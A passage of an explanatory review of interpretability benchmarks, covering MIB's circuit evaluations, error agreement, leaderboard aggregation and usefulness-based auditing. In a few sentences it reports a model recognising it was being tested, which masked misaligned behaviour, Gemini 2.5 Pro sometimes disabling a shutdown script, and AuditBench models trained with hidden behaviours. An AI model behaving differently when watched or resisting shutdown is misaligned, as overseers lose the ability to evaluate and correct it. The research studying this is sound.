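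A model built to have a known circuit may be unlike any model in use. Exact patching did badly on IOI in MIB's known-circuit model but well in GPT-2 Small. Neither result overrules the other, because the first comes from checking against the correct circuit in an artificial model, while the second relies on a substitute for the correct circuit in an ordinary one.

### A fixed set ages

MIB's tasks and models have stayed the same since 2025, so researchers can compare a method from 2026 directly with the original baselines. But the models have become dated, since GPT-2 Small is from 2019 and the other three are from 2024.

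For comparison, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied the behaviour of five open models.

| | MIB's language models | Models studied in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | GPT-2 Small (117M) | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Largest | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
| Typical output | A name, number or option letter | Whole replies to users, including code and stories |

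The largest open model in the study has about 50 times as many parameters as MIB's largest. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as assistants in their experiments. Outside researchers can't patch these three models because the weights aren't public.

Size is only one difference. Martian, an interpretability company, points out that most mechanistic methods study a single pass through a model, while a reasoning model produces its answer over many passes and may use outside tools. A circuit for one token would explain only one step of that process.

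Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "living benchmark" and intend to update it. But if they added a model, someone would have to run the older methods on it before including it in a fair average.

### Good circuits can miss the model's mistakes

MIB favours task-model pairs on which the model is accurate, and its concept track leaves out every prompt the model gets wrong. But a full explanation of a model's behaviour should also cover its mistakes.

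Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits do this. They used two measures:

- **Correct agreement:** among prompts that the model answers correctly, the share on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- **Error agreement:** among prompts that the model answers wrongly, the share on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

They tested IOI in GPT-2 Small, Docstring in a four-layer model, and six task-model pairs built from MIB's data. They left out MIB's addition and multiple-choice tasks because these had only seven and five mistakes to study.

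GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. The real circuits come close to this under mean ablation.

| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
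| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | About 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduce fewer than half of the mistakes, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random. EAP-IG's circuit reproduces the most, but it is 16 times as large as ACDC's.

For the pairs from MIB, Zhang and colleagues found circuits with EAP-IG and also calculated MIB's own scores.

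| Task and model | Model's mistakes in the test set | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, Llama | 56 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Easy science, Llama | 91 of 1,188 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Easy science, Gemma | 261 of 1,188 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Hard science, Llama | 122 of 586 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Hard science, Gemma | 237 of 586 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hard science, Qwen | 271 of 586 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

MIB excludes the hard science task for Gemma and Qwen, yet the CMD on that task is better here for both models than for Llama, so a good CMD doesn't require an accurate model.

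A good CMD score doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. On the hard science task in Gemma, a circuit with 1% of the edges had 80.3% agreement with the model on correct answers but only 54.4% on errors. Circuits that small hardly affect CMD, but on the easy science task in Gemma, the two rates still differed by 15 to 21 percentage points in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges.

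The formula for faithfulness may be part of the reason. The counterfactual science prompts relabel options A to D as 1 to 4. If the right answer is D, Mueller and colleagues' formula compares the logit of "D" with the logit of "4". The model may wrongly prefer B and the circuit may prefer C, but the formula includes neither of those logits.

### Are mistakes just close calls?

Models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and then a small disturbance can change the answer. To test whether this explains the gap, Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. For a circuit with 2% of the edges on hard science in Llama, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% on wrong answers, so near-ties explain the whole gap in that case. They explain little of it for Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, where agreement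 was still 94.9% on right answers and 14.8% on wrong ones. The gaps on easy science in Gemma also come from this matched comparison.

Mistakes are also rare in the data used to find most of these circuits, but that can't be the full explanation, because in Gemma, 38% of the training examples for hard science were mistakes. Giving mistakes half the total weight in ACDC's search on IOI raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 10,000 ordinary prompts, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 24 more mistakes and about 760 fewer correct answers.

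A more targeted change worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to Wang and colleagues' circuit at particular token positions, and made 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind raised error agreement to 41.3% at most.

They also traced some of the mistakes to the object in the sentence. In "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", for example, the bone can influence which name the model chooses. When they replaced the information about the object with information about a snack, the larger circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. At least some of the mistakes therefore have a cause inside the model that the original circuit leaves out.

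Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of agreement, but consider error agreement a necessary test rather than proof that a circuit is correct. The test also needs enough mistakes to give a precise estimate. With the 56 mistakes from subtraction, the margin of error can reach 13 percentage points. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, so the test requires harder tasks, while MIB's accuracy rule favours easier ones.

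### Mean score, mean rank or every pair

Even when the tasks and models are fixed, which method comes first can depend on how researchers summarise the results. The table summarises MIB's public CMD scores in two ways for three versions of EAP, across the 11 columns for ordinary language models. All three versions use counterfactual ablation. For the mean rank, the best method in each column gets rank 1, and tied methods get the average of the ranks they occupy.

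| Method | Mean CMD | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.075 | 2.14 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.068 | 2.00 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.095 | 1.86 |

EAP-IG-activations comes last by mean score but first by mean rank. It is often slightly better than the other methods but much worse on science questions in Llama, where it scores 0.30 and 0.37. Those two results strongly affect its mean score, but in the mean rank, losing by 0.19 counts the same as losing by 0.01.

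Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table. Adding EAP with mean ablation shrinks the gap between the two EAP-IG versions from 0.14 to 0.05, although neither version's scores change.

Missing cells can reverse the order too. UGS has scores for only three of the 11 columns.

| Treatment of missing cells | Mean CMD of UGS | Mean CMD of EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|
| Average whatever scores each method has | 0.087 | 0.095 |
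| Use only the three columns that both cover | 0.087 | 0.030 |
| Give each missing cell the score of a random ranking | 0.547 | 0.095 |

UGS wins under the first rule only because it skips the columns that are hardest for its rival. The second rule is the fairest test of accuracy, but it ignores eight results. The third penalises UGS for needing too much memory, which is reasonable for someone studying Llama but not for someone studying only GPT-2 Small.

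Reporting every pair avoids these choices. It also shows that EAP-IG-activations has a problem with science questions in Llama, which neither average reveals. A leaderboard that also reports a single number should at least compare methods on the same columns.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

Some researchers would judge a method by whether it helps with a stated purpose, such as checking a model for hidden goals. They think finding circuits and concepts on set tasks is the wrong test. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team adopted this view in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, and its leader defended it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

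The team recommends working on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal. Its main example is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The researchers improved how well SAEs reconstructed activations, but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. They learned more from a practical test, in which classifiers built on SAE features mostly didn't perform better on unfamiliar data.

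Their best example of why methods should be judged by results comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate was 0%, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

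Sometimes the best method doesn't examine the model's internals. When DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied. MIB would have no way to evaluate this method. The team also considers GPT-2 Small too different from current models to be a generally useful setting, although they accept that good projects can use it.

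*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging research partly by what its explanations enable people to do. Martian warns against "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, and wants benchmarks to include simple alternatives such as prompting. AxBench already includes them. *Pando* (2026) scores methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behaviour compared with methods that don't look inside it.

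This is a strong objection to choosing an audit tool by its CPR, but a weaker one to using MIB to test explanations, since prompting doesn't provide explanations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats pragmatic work and the search for complete mechanistic understanding as separate approaches with different goals.

People also disagree about how soon research should pay off. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity and have uses nobody could have predicted. The team grants that this might be true, but thinks too many researchers already work this way.

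### Usefulness also depends on the task and the model

A benchmark that measures usefulness still has to fix a task and a model. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into them. Tools that don't use the model's internals did best overall, though tools that do helped on some models. Findings from models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents also often failed to carry over to models that had learned it from example conversations.

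Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that had helped in earlier audits of this kind also help with behaviour that nobody had planted. The tools were SAEs and two that describe activations in ordinary language. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

An AI agent then had to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. A change counted as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by no more than 15. The agent predicted either from the conversation alone or with one of the tools as well. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and the result was similar with three different agents.

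In this test, the agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them could have let it come close to running the experiment instead of predicting the result. This restriction rules out activation patching and steering, so the test provides no evidence about most methods in MIB's circuit track. Karvonen and colleagues also note that predicting the effect of a prompt change isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could try the change.

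The results of usefulness tests also depend on the person or agent using the tool. In *AuditBench*, tools sometimes produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. A low score could mean that the tool is poor or that the agent used it badly. To compare tools fairly, researchers would have to keep the user the same, as well as the task and the model.
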